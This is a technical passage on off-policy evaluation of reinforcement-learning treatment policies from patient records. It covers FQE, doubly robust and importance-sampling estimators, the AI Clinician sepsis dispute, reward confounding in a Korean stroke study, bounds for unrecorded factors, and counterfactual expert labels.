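The fitted function is hard to check on new patients because their records don't contain the quantity it predicts, which is future reward under the target policy. One can compute the gap between Q̂ and the target y at each step, but van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026) explain in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* why the squared gap can favour the wrong function. Suppose half the patients in state A move to state B, where everyone survives and scores 1, and half move to state C, where everyone dies and scores 0. Without discounting, the correct predictions for A, B and C are 0.5, 1 and 0. Their squared gaps add up to 0.25 per patient, all from the unpredictable step out of A. Predictions of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25 are wrong for B and C, but their squared gaps add up to only 0.125.

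For the correct function, the gaps average zero in every kind of situation, even though individual gaps are large. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore fit several candidate functions and test each in the situations where its predictions differ from the others'. A candidate loses the comparison if its gaps there do not average zero. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the simpler version of their method was often more accurate than an earlier tournament method, and on a second benchmark it performed about as well. The gaps are still calculated from r̂, so a function that perfectly predicts the wrong reward would win the tournament.

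The *model-based estimate* also relies on prediction, but of the next state. The analyst fits a patient model to the records, runs the policy in it M times and averages the returns:

$$\hat V_{\text{MB}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t\,\hat r(\tilde s_{t,m},\tilde a_{t,m})$$

The tildes mark simulated states and actions, and H is the longest stay the simulation allows. The assumed reward scores every simulated step, using either the original formula or a version fitted to the records. All the simulator errors described earlier apply, and they can make the estimate too high or too low. Choosing H adds another assumption, because a policy that sends patients home earlier or keeps them alive longer needs a different limit from the one the records suggest.

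### Combining weights and predictions

*Doubly robust* estimation starts with the prediction and uses weighted records to correct it:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n\left[\hat V(s_0) + \sum_t \gamma^t w_{0:t}\left(\hat r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\right)\right]$$

V̂(s) is the average of Q̂(s, a) over the target policy's choices, and w₀:ₜ is the product of the ratios up to step t. The inner brackets show how much better or worse the recorded step went than predicted. Suppose a model predicts a reward of 0.5 after a high dose for each of the ten patients. The rewards of the three high-dose patients differed from that prediction by +0.5, +0.5 and −0.5, so the estimate is 0.5 + 5 × 0.5/10, or 0.75.

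The name refers to the estimate's two chances of being right. If the predictions are correct, the differences average zero whatever the weights are. If the clinicians' probabilities are correct, the weighted differences average exactly the model's error and cancel it. If both are wrong, the estimate is not guaranteed to be right. The correction also needs records in which the action taken matches the policy's choice. Without any, the estimate consists entirely of the model's prediction, as *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) warns.

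Neither chance protects against a wrong reward. The records contain the reward r̂, and the analyst fitted Q̂ to the same r̂, so a dose that scores well but harms the patient produces no discrepancy to correct.

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubly robust estimate for a policy in which a language model proposes treatments that clinicians would be likely to give and a separate value function selects among them. The policy's estimated value exceeded that of the clinicians by 0.214 (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300), and FQE gave a consistent result. The evaluation caps large ratios, which keeps a few patients from dominating the estimate but weakens the correction to the model. The interval describes how much the estimate would vary between samples of patients, but it does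 not account for a shared error in the predictions, the recorded state or the reward.

Agreement with FQE may be weaker evidence than it appears. In *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine*, for example, the doubly robust estimator starts from the FQE predictions, so an error in them can affect both estimates. Zhao recommends treating agreement as a diagnostic and still examining the assumptions the estimators share. Disagreement is more informative, since at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

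### Four policies for sepsis

Gottesman and colleagues tried several of these estimators on the records of 19,275 patients with sepsis. Every four hours, a policy chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). This set-up resembles that of the AI Clinician, a widely discussed sepsis policy from 2018. The team sorted patients' measurements into 750 clusters and used the cluster as the state. They then split the patients at random 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80% and estimating its value on the rest.

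Since survival scored +100 and death −100, no policy could have a value outside that range. The unweighted estimates fell outside it by many orders of magnitude. The model-based estimate varied much less between splits, so a reader who judged the estimators only by consistency would have chosen it. But it put the learned policy near 70, higher than both the clinicians' practice (about 30) and zero mortality (about 50).

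The weighted estimators gave more believable values, so the team used them to compare the learned policy with the clinicians' practice, random treatment and no treatment. The learned policy did slightly better under weighted doubly robust estimation. Estimates of its value lay mostly above the clinicians' average, while those for random treatment and no treatment spread well below it. But the four medians were close together, and this estimator carries over some of the model's overestimation. When the researchers switched to a weighted estimator that used no model, the learned policy's advantage disappeared and no treatment appeared best of the four.

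The learned policy was also unstable. In a separate experiment, Gottesman's team used 100 clusters and repeated the clustering from four new random starting points. The resulting policies chose the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time, give or take 5 points. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original fell to 14%. The patients, reward and learning method stayed the same. Many treatments may have had almost equal estimated values, in which case the disagreements would have little effect on the score. They would still matter to a doctor asked to follow one of these policies, because an arbitrary step in preparing the data would decide most of its recommendations.

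### Why withholding treatment can score well

The no-treatment policy gives non-zero weight only to patients who received neither fluid nor vasopressors at any point. Doctors leave such patients untreated because they are not very ill, and most of them survive. Their survival then raises the policy's estimated value.

Adjusting for severity can fail to fix this even when the records measure severity perfectly. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, half are mildly ill and half are severely ill. Clinicians leave half of the mild cases untreated, but only one severe case in a thousand. Among mild cases, 4% die with or without treatment. Among severe cases, 38% die with treatment and all would die without it. Mortality is therefore 21% under the clinicians' decisions and would be 52% if nobody received treatment.

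In about 61% of samples of this size, no severe patient went untreated. In those samples, the usable records are about 250 mild cases with equal weights, and weighted importance sampling estimates mortality under the no-treatment policy at 4%. If a sample includes one untreated severe case, that case has a weight of 1,000 and the estimate rises to 68%.

The ESS is little help here. It is 250 when the estimate is 4% and about 2 when the estimate is 68%, so it looks best when the estimate is furthest from the truth. It measures how evenly the weights are spread across the patients who match the policy, and does not account for kinds of patients who are missing. The average weight is a better warning sign, because it should be close to 1 and is only 0.5 when the estimate is 4%. That check becomes less reliable when analysts have to estimate the clinicians' probabilities.

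Nanayakkara and colleagues describe a more worrying version, in which a policy withholds treatment only from critical patients. Most of the negative rewards come from patients who die, and clinicians almost never leave such patients untreated. Their weights therefore fall towards zero, and most of the deaths drop out of the estimate. A search for the highest-scoring policy could select such a policy without anyone intending it. Gottesman's team saw something similar during training, before any off-policy evaluation. Learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, because aggressive treatment went together with death in the records and there were no untreated patients of that severity to show that the alternative was worse.

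Simpler comparisons can mislead in the same way. Some researchers plot mortality against the difference between the dose given and the dose recommended, and take low mortality at zero difference as support for the policy. Gottesman and colleagues got a U-shaped curve of this kind for their learned policy, then found the same shape for a random policy and a policy of no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses, and most recommended doses were small on the scale of the plot, so all three curves largely reflected the higher mortality of patients on high doses.

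### Which estimator ranks policies best

A developer choosing among candidate policies can use inaccurate value estimates if they rank the policies correctly. In *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tang and Wiens (2021) tested how well estimates rank policies, using a sepsis simulator that let them calculate each policy's true value. They generated records of 10,000 patients for training and another 10,000 for evaluation, trained 96 policies with different settings, and repeated the experiment ten times. They measured the rank correlation between estimated and true values, which is 1 when the two orderings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

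| Score used to rank the policies | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Model-based estimate | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust, using FQE | 0.64 |
| The learner's own Q-values | below 0.3 |

The last row covers a common shortcut, ranking policies by the future reward that each learning program's own function predicts. These scores include overestimates because each program chose its actions for their high predicted values. FQE removes much of this problem by fitting a new function for a policy that no longer changes.

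The model-based estimate put nearly every policy's value close to zero, on a scale from −1 to 1. The fitted model was too pessimistic here, whereas Gottesman's was too optimistic, so there is no standard correction. The doubly robust method did worse than either of its components and sometimes selected a policy whose true value was more than 0.5 below the best. All the methods did better at producing a shortlist, as the five highest-scoring policies usually included one almost as good as the best. Tang and Wiens suggest using weighted importance sampling to reduce the candidates to about 24, then running the slower FQE on those. In their tests, this chose policies about as good as or better than FQE alone did, with less computation.

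These conditions favored FQE. The recorded treatments were random, so every action had good coverage, and policy selection became somewhat worse when the records came from a near-optimal policy with little variation. More importantly for assumed rewards, the estimates and the true values used the same reward, +1 for survival and −1 for death, so the reward error was zero by design. The correlation of 0.89 therefore shows how well FQE ranks policies when the reward is right, and FQE could rank them just as accurately by a bad proxy.

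Newer comparisons mostly follow this pattern. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) uses real sepsis records, with a reward for each fall in an organ failure score and some of the rewards missing. The target policy's true value for these patients is unknown, so the paper measures each method's bias relative to FQE run with all the rewards present. This fairly tests how well a method handles missing rewards, but the FQE reference is itself an estimate under an assumed reward.

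*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) studies programmes that can serve only a fixed number of people and tests whether the ESS can warn of unreliable estimates in advance. It presents the ESS as useful for ranking that risk, which is compatible with the ESS's failure in the no-treatment example, where an entire group was absent. In its benchmark, estimates were also too high when analysts fitted and evaluated a policy on the same people. Splitting the data only for the supporting models, while keeping the policy fixed, made the overestimation worse than in plain doubly robust estimation, so the policy itself has to be fitted on different people from those used to evaluate it.

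Alves and colleagues use these estimates to screen candidates and do not expect them to guarantee how the candidates will rank in live use, even with randomised records and known probabilities. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further, suggesting that a narrow interval above the behaviour policy's value indicates safe deployment. That reading is reasonable when the reward is the real outcome, coverage is good and the state records what influenced the decisions. In the heparin study, where the reward was a clotting test, a narrow interval would show only that the policy keeps the test result in range more often, and the hospital would still not know how many patients would bleed.

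## Patient outcomes as rewards

A hospital that doubts a clotting test or a glucose formula can instead use the patient's final outcome, such as survival or disability, as the reward. This removes much of the reward error, because these outcomes are close to what patients care about. But doctors choose different treatments for patients who are sicker to begin with, and these patients also do worse, so the records link some treatments to bad outcomes that the treatments did not cause. Epidemiologists call this *confounding by indication*.

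Doctors give anticoagulants to people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, to prevent clots that cause strokes. Yet in the Korean stroke registry used in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, patients with atrial fibrillation who received anticoagulants had a stroke recurrence rate about one percentage point higher than those who did not, even after statistical adjustment. The patients given anticoagulants had also arrived with more severe strokes, averaging 6.8 on the National Institutes of Health Stroke Scale (NIHSS), where higher is worse, compared with 4.2 for the others. Only 527 patients went without the drugs, too few for the adjustment to be reliable. A policy trained on these recurrences could learn to withhold a useful treatment.

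### The AI Clinician

Confounding can also make a policy look better than it is, and this possibility was central to a dispute over the AI Clinician sepsis policy. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, doctors traditionally gave sepsis patients intravenous fluids to bring their mean blood pressure above 65 mmHg, and added vasopressors if fluids were not enough. Doctors still disagree about how to balance the two.

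In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues proposed learning that balance from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients from Boston hospitals. As *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes, the program divided each stay into four-hour blocks, assigned the patient to one of 750 states in each block, and suggested doses of fluid and vasopressor. The reward was based on survival to 90 days, and returns could range from −100 to +100.

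The paper claimed that the policy's value, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was "on average reliably higher" than the clinicians'. It also claimed that, in a separate, large group of patients, mortality was lowest where doctors' doses matched the policy's. The second claim is weak evidence, because Gottesman's team (which included Komorowski and Celi) got similar mortality curves for a random policy and for no treatment.

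Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) challenged the AI Clinician in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, focusing on the doses it recommended for individual patients. Its developers replied within weeks in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2019), which also restates the main objections.

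The most serious objection was that a policy of giving no drugs at all scored higher than the clinicians in most runs of the evaluation. Jeter's team suspected that the AI policy benefited from the same effect. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the no-drug score was misleading because it came only from the healthiest patients. They argued that this did not explain the AI policy's score, since the AI policy gives more vasopressor on average than doctors do. They also pointed out that the clinicians' practice had the lowest value of the three, even though it is closer to no treatment than the AI policy is.

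The reply shows that the AI policy does not simply withhold drugs, but reweighting can favour healthier patients at any dose. Of two patients on a high dose of vasopressor, the one whose doctors matched the policy at every step may have been less ill in ways the 750 states do not capture. The low value of the clinicians' practice does not rule out this bias either, because it is a plain average over all patients, including the sickest, which selective weighting cannot raise.

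Jeter's team also asked how well the underlying patient model fitted the data. In response, the developers simulated 2.5 million courses of treatment under the clinicians' policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the records, and the average stay was 14.51 steps, against 14.42. But a table of how often patients moved between states will reproduce the average mortality of the patients it was built from almost automatically, even if each state mixes mild and severe cases. The fit under the clinicians' doses is therefore weak evidence of what would happen under the AI policy's doses. In 237 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment at most 5% of the time.

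Other parts of the reply are more convincing. Jeter's team tried to reproduce the results with its own model and 5,366 patients, all of whom received both fluids and vasopressors. That selection leaves out the decision whether to start either treatment at all, and results from a different model cannot show whether the original results are reproducible. The team also presented one patient whose doctors had tolerated a mean blood pressure of about 50 mmHg for more than ten hours. The developers answered that one unusual case, with recommendations from a different model, provided no information about the AI Clinician.

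The two teams also disagreed about the reward. Jeter's team argued for short-term goals such as avoiding low blood pressure. Komorowski's team replied that trials had found no difference in mortality between blood-pressure targets, and that treatments which improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can worsen long-term survival. This is a good argument against using those measurements as proxies for survival. But blood pressure responds quickly to a dose, whereas survival at 90 days also depends on the patient's age, other diseases and many later decisions. An estimate based on survival therefore depends more on adjusting correctly for how ill the patients were.

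Some developers combine the two kinds of reward and must decide how much weight to give each. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, studied ventilator settings in 1,118 intensive-care admissions for Covid-19. Their reward combined frequent measures of gas exchange with a final score for death, length of stay and where the patient went afterwards. They trained policies under six weightings of the two parts and tested each policy under the other five. Of 138,240 policies, 17,182 looked good at first, but 44% of these did poorly when the weighting changed. This method can reveal that a policy depends on an arbitrary weighting, but it is less likely to reveal confounding, because every version of the reward uses the same outcomes from the same patients.

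Five years after the sepsis exchange, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, called for a reassessment of the whole approach of learning treatment sequences from records. They criticised inconsistent measures of success, differences in how studies set up the problem, and the lack of simple baselines, and they supported their case with more than 17,000 evaluation experiments. The no-drug policy in the sepsis dispute was such a baseline, and comparing the AI policy only with clinicians would not have exposed the estimator's bias.

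The AI policy may still be better than the clinicians' practice, but the records were not enough to determine whether it is. Its developers described it as a proof of concept that needed prospective testing before clinical use.

Researchers continue to compare patients whose treatment matched a policy with those whose treatment did not. Li, Liu and Kang (2026), in *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, trained a policy to adjust the intensity of herbal treatment for a bowel disease. When the doctor's choice matched the policy, 70.0% of patients were in remission at the next visit, compared with 59.6% when it did not. Patients at the matching visits may simply have had milder disease. The policy's estimated average reward was also higher than the clinicians', at 0.552 against 0.063. However, the reward subtracts points for intensifying treatment in patients without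 active disease, and the clinicians were not trying to avoid that penalty.

### Subtracting prognosis from the reward

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* tests how much of an apparent gain can come from how ill patients were. Its author, Kihun Rhee, analysed 44,894 patients admitted to 20 large Korean hospitals after national treatment guidelines changed in 2018. The policy chose among six options involving clot-preventing drugs and statins, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The main outcome was disability three months later on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death.

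Rhee first tried five families of learning methods with a single reward, and none produced convincing evidence of improvement over the physicians. Rhee then tested 14 reward designs with one method. The standard design was the negative of the disability score divided by 6, minus 0.3 for death and plus 0.1 for a score of 0 or 1. It also included a small reward for the change in stroke severity over the first 24 hours, although about 80% of records lacked that measurement. With this reward, FQE estimated the policy's value to be 0.0069 higher than the physicians' (p = 0.048).

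The next design subtracted a further 0.2 if the patient deteriorated by at least four NIHSS points within 72 hours. The estimated gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), which looks like strong statistical evidence, but the gain was small, since one point on the disability scale is worth 0.167 in these units.

Rhee then removed the part of the outcome that was predictable without knowing the treatment. A model made of many small decision trees predicted each patient's three-month disability from 743 facts that excluded treatment, after training on other patients. These predictions accounted for 70% of the variation in outcomes. The new final reward was

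$$r_T = -\frac{Y - \hat f(x_0)}{6}$$

where Y is the patient's actual disability score and f̂(x₀) is the predicted one. A patient with an expected score of 4 who ends at 3 now earns about +0.17. A patient with an expected score of 1 who ends at 2 earns about −0.17, despite being less disabled. The correlation between the final reward and stroke severity on arrival fell from −0.52 to −0.05.

With this reward, the gain was 0.0033 (p = 0.132), which is not reliably different from zero. The gain was also not reliably different from zero (0.0025, p = 0.291) when Rhee restored the deterioration penalty but subtracted its predicted value too.

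The last design changed two parts of the reward, so Rhee used a *2×2 design* to separate their effects. This design combines each of two versions of one part with each of two versions of the other, so Rhee could measure the effect of each change while holding the other part fixed. The estimated gains were as follows.

| Final disability score | No deterioration penalty | With penalty | Penalty minus its prediction |
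|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | +0.0069 | +0.0101 | not listed |
| Prediction subtracted | +0.0033 | −0.0065 | +0.0025 |

With the penalty in place, subtracting predicted disability lowered the estimate from +0.0101 to −0.0065, making the policy appear worse than the physicians. Adjusting the penalty as well raised the estimate by 0.0090, to +0.0025, but this change was not statistically significant (p = 0.279). Rhee reports the first change as 218.6% of the net fall from +0.0101 to +0.0025. The figure exceeds 100% because the second adjustment offset part of the first.

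The paper describes the design as a comparison of raw and adjusted penalties, but its reported averages match the first two columns of the table, which compare a penalty with no penalty. Across those columns, subtracting predicted disability lowered the gain by 0.0101 on average (p = 0.001). The reduction was much larger with the penalty than without it. Rhee's explanation is that severe strokes make both early deterioration and later disability more likely, so the penalty adds to the influence of severity.

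The result also held for disability after one year. Among 35,744 patients with a longer follow-up, the estimated gain fell from 0.0133 (p = 0.001) to −0.0004 (p = 0.843) after the subtraction.

In theory, the subtraction should not change the comparison between two fixed policies. Both would treat the same patients, so both would lose the same amount on average, which is the condition described earlier for a harmless reward change. The fall therefore suggests a fault in the estimate. The effect of treatment was much smaller than the effect of illness, and FQE probably attributed some of the effect of illness to treatment. The subtraction removed most of the predictable variation, so less of it could be misattributed.

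Rhee calls the problem *reward-embedded confounding*. Including prognosis in a reward does harm only if the estimator confuses it with the effect of treatment. Other differences may also have contributed to the fall. The paper refers to a separate policy for the adjusted reward, so the estimates may not all describe the same policy. The adjusted final reward also drops the extra points for death and good recovery, but the gain also disappeared with the one-year rewards, which do not have those points.

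### Why the E-value gave false comfort

Before the adjustment, the gain of 0.0101 had passed a common test for confounding. The *E-value*, which VanderWeele and Ding proposed in 2017, measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be associated with both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

For example, if treated patients are twice as likely to recover, the E-value is 3.4. An unrecorded factor could explain the whole association only if its risk ratios with treatment and with recovery were both about 3.4, or if one was weaker and the other stronger.

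The estimator had not separated the severity of these strokes from the effect of treatment. The gain of 0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which seems to rule out any plausible hidden factor, but the E-value does not test for this problem because it concerns factors missing from the records, and severity was recorded.

The E-value was also inflated. A difference in policy value is not a risk ratio, so Rhee converted it by dividing the gain by its standard error and taking the exponential. With this method, even a small gain can produce a large risk ratio if the estimate is precise. A gain equivalent to about 0.06 points on the disability scale became a risk ratio of about 9.4. Rhee's standard error treated the analysis as three independent repetitions. Treating all 15 rounds of training and testing as independent would raise the E-value to 302 without changing the gain. Rhee acknowledges that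 the conversion is non-standard and probably gives values that are too high. A high value mainly shows that repeated analyses of the same records gave similar answers, and those analyses could all share the same bias.

### How far the stroke result can be trusted

The study has one author, an employee of a medical AI company, and uses patient data from one national registry. Access to the data is restricted, so other researchers cannot easily repeat the analysis. The hospitals followed treatment guidelines closely, which left little room for any policy to improve on their decisions. 98.3% of the recorded patient features barely changed between the two decisions, so the study provides little evidence about treatments that doctors adjust many times.

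The subtraction may also have removed part of a real treatment effect. About 90% of the patients received statins. If doctors nearly always prescribe a drug to a certain type of patient, a model that predicts the outcome from the patient's type will include the drug's benefit in its prediction. To measure this, Rhee added treatment effects of known size to artificial outcomes and recovered about three-quarters of the added effect after the subtraction. A separate calculation suggested that the subtraction could remove at most 27% of an effect. Correcting for that loss raises the gain from 0.0033 to 0.0045, still under 3% of one point on the disability scale. But the calculation assumes that treatment helps everyone equally, and a personalised policy is most useful when treatment helps some patients more than others.

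Rhee also compared statin with non-statin patients using a simpler method that fits one outcome model to each group. The apparent benefit of statins fell by 75% after the subtraction, and by 90% when the comparison was limited to patients who had a reasonable chance of either treatment. These results support the view that prognosis accounted for most of the apparent benefit, but they are only partly independent evidence because the comparison used the same patients and predictions of disability.

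### Bounds for unrecorded factors

No calculation can recover the exact value of a policy if factors missing from the records can influence decisions without limit. One can instead assume a limit and calculate the highest and lowest values consistent with it. A common form of the assumption restricts how far an unrecorded factor u can shift the odds of a treatment:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{b(a\mid s,u)\,/\,(1-b(a\mid s,u))}{b(a\mid s)\,/\,(1-b(a\mid s))} \;\le\; \Gamma$$

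Here b(a | s) is the probability of treatment a estimated from the recorded state s, and b(a | s, u) is the probability once u is also known. If Γ is 1, unrecorded factors do not affect the choice of treatment, and if Γ is 2, they can at most double or halve its odds. The analyst raises Γ until the policy's lowest possible value no longer exceeds the clinicians' value. Someone who knows the disease then has to judge whether confounding of that strength is plausible, because Γ cannot be estimated from the records.

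*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati et al., 2020) shows that even a little confounding can cause severe bias if it affects every decision, because the bias can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. If Γ is 1.2, the correct weight of a patient with 14 decisions could be as much as 13 times the estimated one. Bounds that allow for confounding at every decision soon become too wide to use, so the paper derives bounds for cases in which an unrecorded factor affects only one decision. This assumption might be reasonable if a doctor makes the first choice at the bedside and later choices follow a recorded protocol, but it would be hard to defend for sepsis, where doctors reassess the patient continually.

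*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) addresses sequences of decisions with no fixed end. Its bounds build on the state-marginalised weighting described earlier.

Both methods take the reward as given, so their bounds contain the policy's value under that reward if the other assumptions hold. In the stroke study, the reward was disability, but clot-preventing drugs mainly prevent further strokes and do less to restore lost function. Narrow bounds on disability would leave the effect on further strokes unknown. The bounds also would not have revealed the stroke study's other problem, because at Γ = 1 they reduce to an ordinary estimate and keep any error in how it separates the effect of recorded severity from the effect of treatment.

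### A gain that awaits a prospective test

In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) took more precautions than most earlier researchers. Loop diuretics remove excess fluid through the urine, and doctors disagree about when to start and stop them. The team used 36,570 admissions of patients who needed oxygen at one Michigan hospital. They trained the policy on admissions from 2015–2018 and tested it on 6,805 admissions from 2019. The reward was +100 for leaving hospital alive and −100 for dying there.

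The policy divides patients into 60 states and chooses each day whether to give a diuretic. In 36 states, where the choice seemed to make little difference, it leaves the decision to the doctor. In 22 others, it recommends what most doctors already do. It departs from the usual choice only in the remaining two, where it always recommends the drug but doctors gave it about 35% of the time.

Across the 2019 admissions, the policy lowered estimated mortality from 6.2% to 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval for the reduction of roughly 0 to 1.1 percentage points. Among the 2,152 admissions that passed through either of the two disputed states, the estimate fell from 3.8% to 2.2%. The effective sample size for this group was 550, so the 2.2% estimate is based on the equivalent of about 12 deaths. Three other estimators gave similar improvements.

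Lee's team also checked whether its estimate of mortality under the clinicians' behaviour matched the true mortality in 2019, and both figures were 6.2%. But the effective sample size in that check equalled the number of admissions, which happens only when every patient has the same weight. The estimate was therefore just the recorded death rate, and the match does not show that the states capture what influenced the doctors.

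Confounding could explain the gain in the disputed states. Patients there were slightly older than average and had mild kidney impairment, which Lee and colleagues suggest may have made doctors hesitate to give diuretics. Kidney measurements also varied widely within each state. If doctors gave diuretics mainly to patients with healthier kidneys, those patients might have survived more often even without the drug. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because across all 60 states doctors tended to give diuretics to patients with worse kidney readings.

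A simplified case with a single decision shows how much confounding it would take to explain the benefit. Suppose 35% of patients in a state receive the drug and 2.2% of those die. If the other 65% had received it too, their mortality could have been anywhere from 2.2% divided by Γ to 2.2% multiplied by Γ. With Γ = 1.5, mortality if everyone received the drug would be between 1.7% and 2.9%, well below the existing 3.8%. With Γ = 2, the range is 1.5% to 3.6%, just below the existing rate. The upper limit reaches 3.8% when Γ is about 2.1, so an unrecorded factor that shifted the odds of treatment by slightly more than a factor of two could account for the whole benefit.

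Lee and colleagues present the result as a preliminary step towards choosing policies for prospective study. Since the policy contradicts usual practice in only two states, a trial could enrol just the patients who reach them. If the estimated reduction from 3.8% to 2.2% is right, the trial would need about 1,800 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, by a standard calculation. At the 2019 rate, this one hospital would admit that many eligible patients in less than two years.

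## Outcomes labelled by experts

A trial of the diuretic policy would show what happens when patients receive a drug that their doctors would usually have withheld. Before starting one, the hospital could ask doctors what they expect to happen. Their judgements can fill gaps in the records, but they are still assumed rewards, and they can be wrong in ways that cannot be detected from the records.

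### What to ask an expert

The easiest label for an expert to give is a score for an outcome that occurred. A doctor might read the notes on a patient's stay and rate the recovery from 1 to 5. The doctor doesn't have to predict anything, but the rating provides no information about treatments the patient did not receive.

Experts can also compare two courses of events and choose the better one. This avoids the problem that one doctor's rating of 4 may be another doctor's 3. However, a comparison identifies the better outcome without showing how much better it is, and that matters because a policy's value is an average over outcomes. For example, a policy might shorten most hospital stays by a day but cause kidney failure in a few patients. To decide whether it is an improvement, someone has to judge how many days in hospital are as bad as one case of kidney failure.

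A *counterfactual annotation* is an expert's judgement of what would have followed an action that nobody took. For a patient who received 2 units of insulin, the expert might estimate what the reward would have been with 6 units. Of these requests to experts, only the request for counterfactual annotations can add information about untried actions to the records.

When treatment has many steps, the question must also state who is assumed to make the later decisions. Suppose a patient with sepsis received a high dose of vasopressor, and an expert has to estimate the chance of survival after a low dose. The chance might be 80% if the usual doctors make the later decisions, because they will raise the dose when blood pressure falls, but 60% if the target policy makes them and keeps the dose low. The second figure is the one required to estimate the target policy's value. Tang and Wiens (2023),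 in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, therefore require each label to equal, on average, the future reward of the untaken action when the target policy makes every later choice, so each new target policy requires new labels. They consider such labels difficult or even impossible to obtain in practice, and expect doctors to answer with usual care in mind.

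### Why labels cannot be added as extra records

Suppose a data set has 100 patients in each of two states. Clinicians always give treatment A in the first state and treatment B in the second, while the target policy gives everyone B. Treatment B yields a reward of 0.8 in the first state and 0.4 in the second, so the policy's true value is 0.6. Nobody in the first state received B, so an expert labels those 100 patients with the exact reward they would have had under B.

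If the analyst adds the labels as 100 new patients, the data seem to contain 200 patients in the first state and 100 in the second. The estimate becomes (200 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.4)/300, or 0.67, even though every label is correct. A second expert who also labelled everyone correctly would raise the estimate to 0.70.

Tang and Wiens solve this by giving each patient a total weight of 1 and dividing it between the recorded action and the labels. For a single decision, a patient's contribution to the estimate is

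$$\hat v = w_a\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{b^{+}(a\mid s)}\,r \;+\; \sum_{\tilde a \neq a} w_{\tilde a}\,\frac{\pi(\tilde a\mid s)}{b^{+}(\tilde a\mid s)}\,g_{\tilde a}$$

Here r is the recorded reward for action a, g is the label for an untaken action ã, and the w's are the shares of the patient's weight. The denominator b⁺ is the average share that an action receives among patients in state s. It replaces the clinicians' probability of choosing the action, which is the denominator in ordinary importance sampling.

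In the example, the recorded A and the label for B each get half the weight for every first-state patient. The label contributes ½ × (1/½) × 0.8 = 0.8, and the record of A contributes nothing because the policy never chooses A. Second-state patients have no labels and contribute 0.4 each, so the average is 0.6.

Correct weighting does not correct errors in the labels. If the expert overrates B by 0.1 in the first state, those patients contribute 0.9 and the estimate is 0.65. All of the expert's error in that state enters the estimate because no patient there received B. If half of them had received B, and the expert had labelled each untaken treatment, then with equal shares only half of the error would enter and the estimate would be 0.625.

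With a label for every untaken action and equal shares, the formula becomes much simpler:

$$\hat v = \pi(a\mid s)\,r + \sum_{\tilde a\neq a}\pi(\tilde a\mid s)\,g_{\tilde a}$$

The formula no longer contains the clinicians' probabilities, which analysts usually have to estimate. For a policy that always recommends a single action, it uses the recorded reward when the clinician agreed with the policy and the label when the clinician did not.

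Over many steps, the same rule uses a patient's recorded rewards until the policy first disagrees with the clinician, and an expert's label for everything afterwards. At GLUCOSE's rate of agreement with clinicians, labels would replace the records from the first hour for nearly three-quarters of patients. The result would depend mostly on the experts' forecast of how the policy would perform, and only a little on real outcomes.

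Labelling every possible treatment at every step would also take about 1.2 million labels for the 3,855 sepsis patients in Gottesman's test group, with 25 possible treatments per step and an average of 13 steps per patient. To evaluate one policy with a fixed recommendation for each state, the hospital could ask only about the recommendation at the first disagreement, which requires at most one label per patient. But the doctors could then work out which treatments the policy prefers. Tang and Wiens consider it an advantage of their method that annotators don't have to know this, because the annotators' opinion of the policy is then less likely to influence their answers.

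### Biased, noisy and missing labels

Tang and Wiens tested the method in a sepsis simulator. They used a near-optimal policy with some random choices to generate 50 sets of records, each with 1,000 simulated patients. They then estimated the values of other policies and compared the estimates with the true values. The labels also came from the simulator. In the table below, the error is the root mean squared error on a reward scale from −1 to 1. The last column shows how often the estimate correctly ranked a policy above or below the one that generated the records.

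| Use of labels | Error | Rank correlation | Correct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0.113 | 0.60 | 76.5% |
| Perfect labels added as extra records | 0.128 | 0.09 | 50.0% |
| Perfect labels, reweighted | 0.013 | 0.995 | 95.7% |
| Labels that assume the recorded policy's later decisions, reweighted | 0.070 | 0.96 | 86.8% |
| The same labels after a correction | 0.028 | 0.98 | 90.1% |

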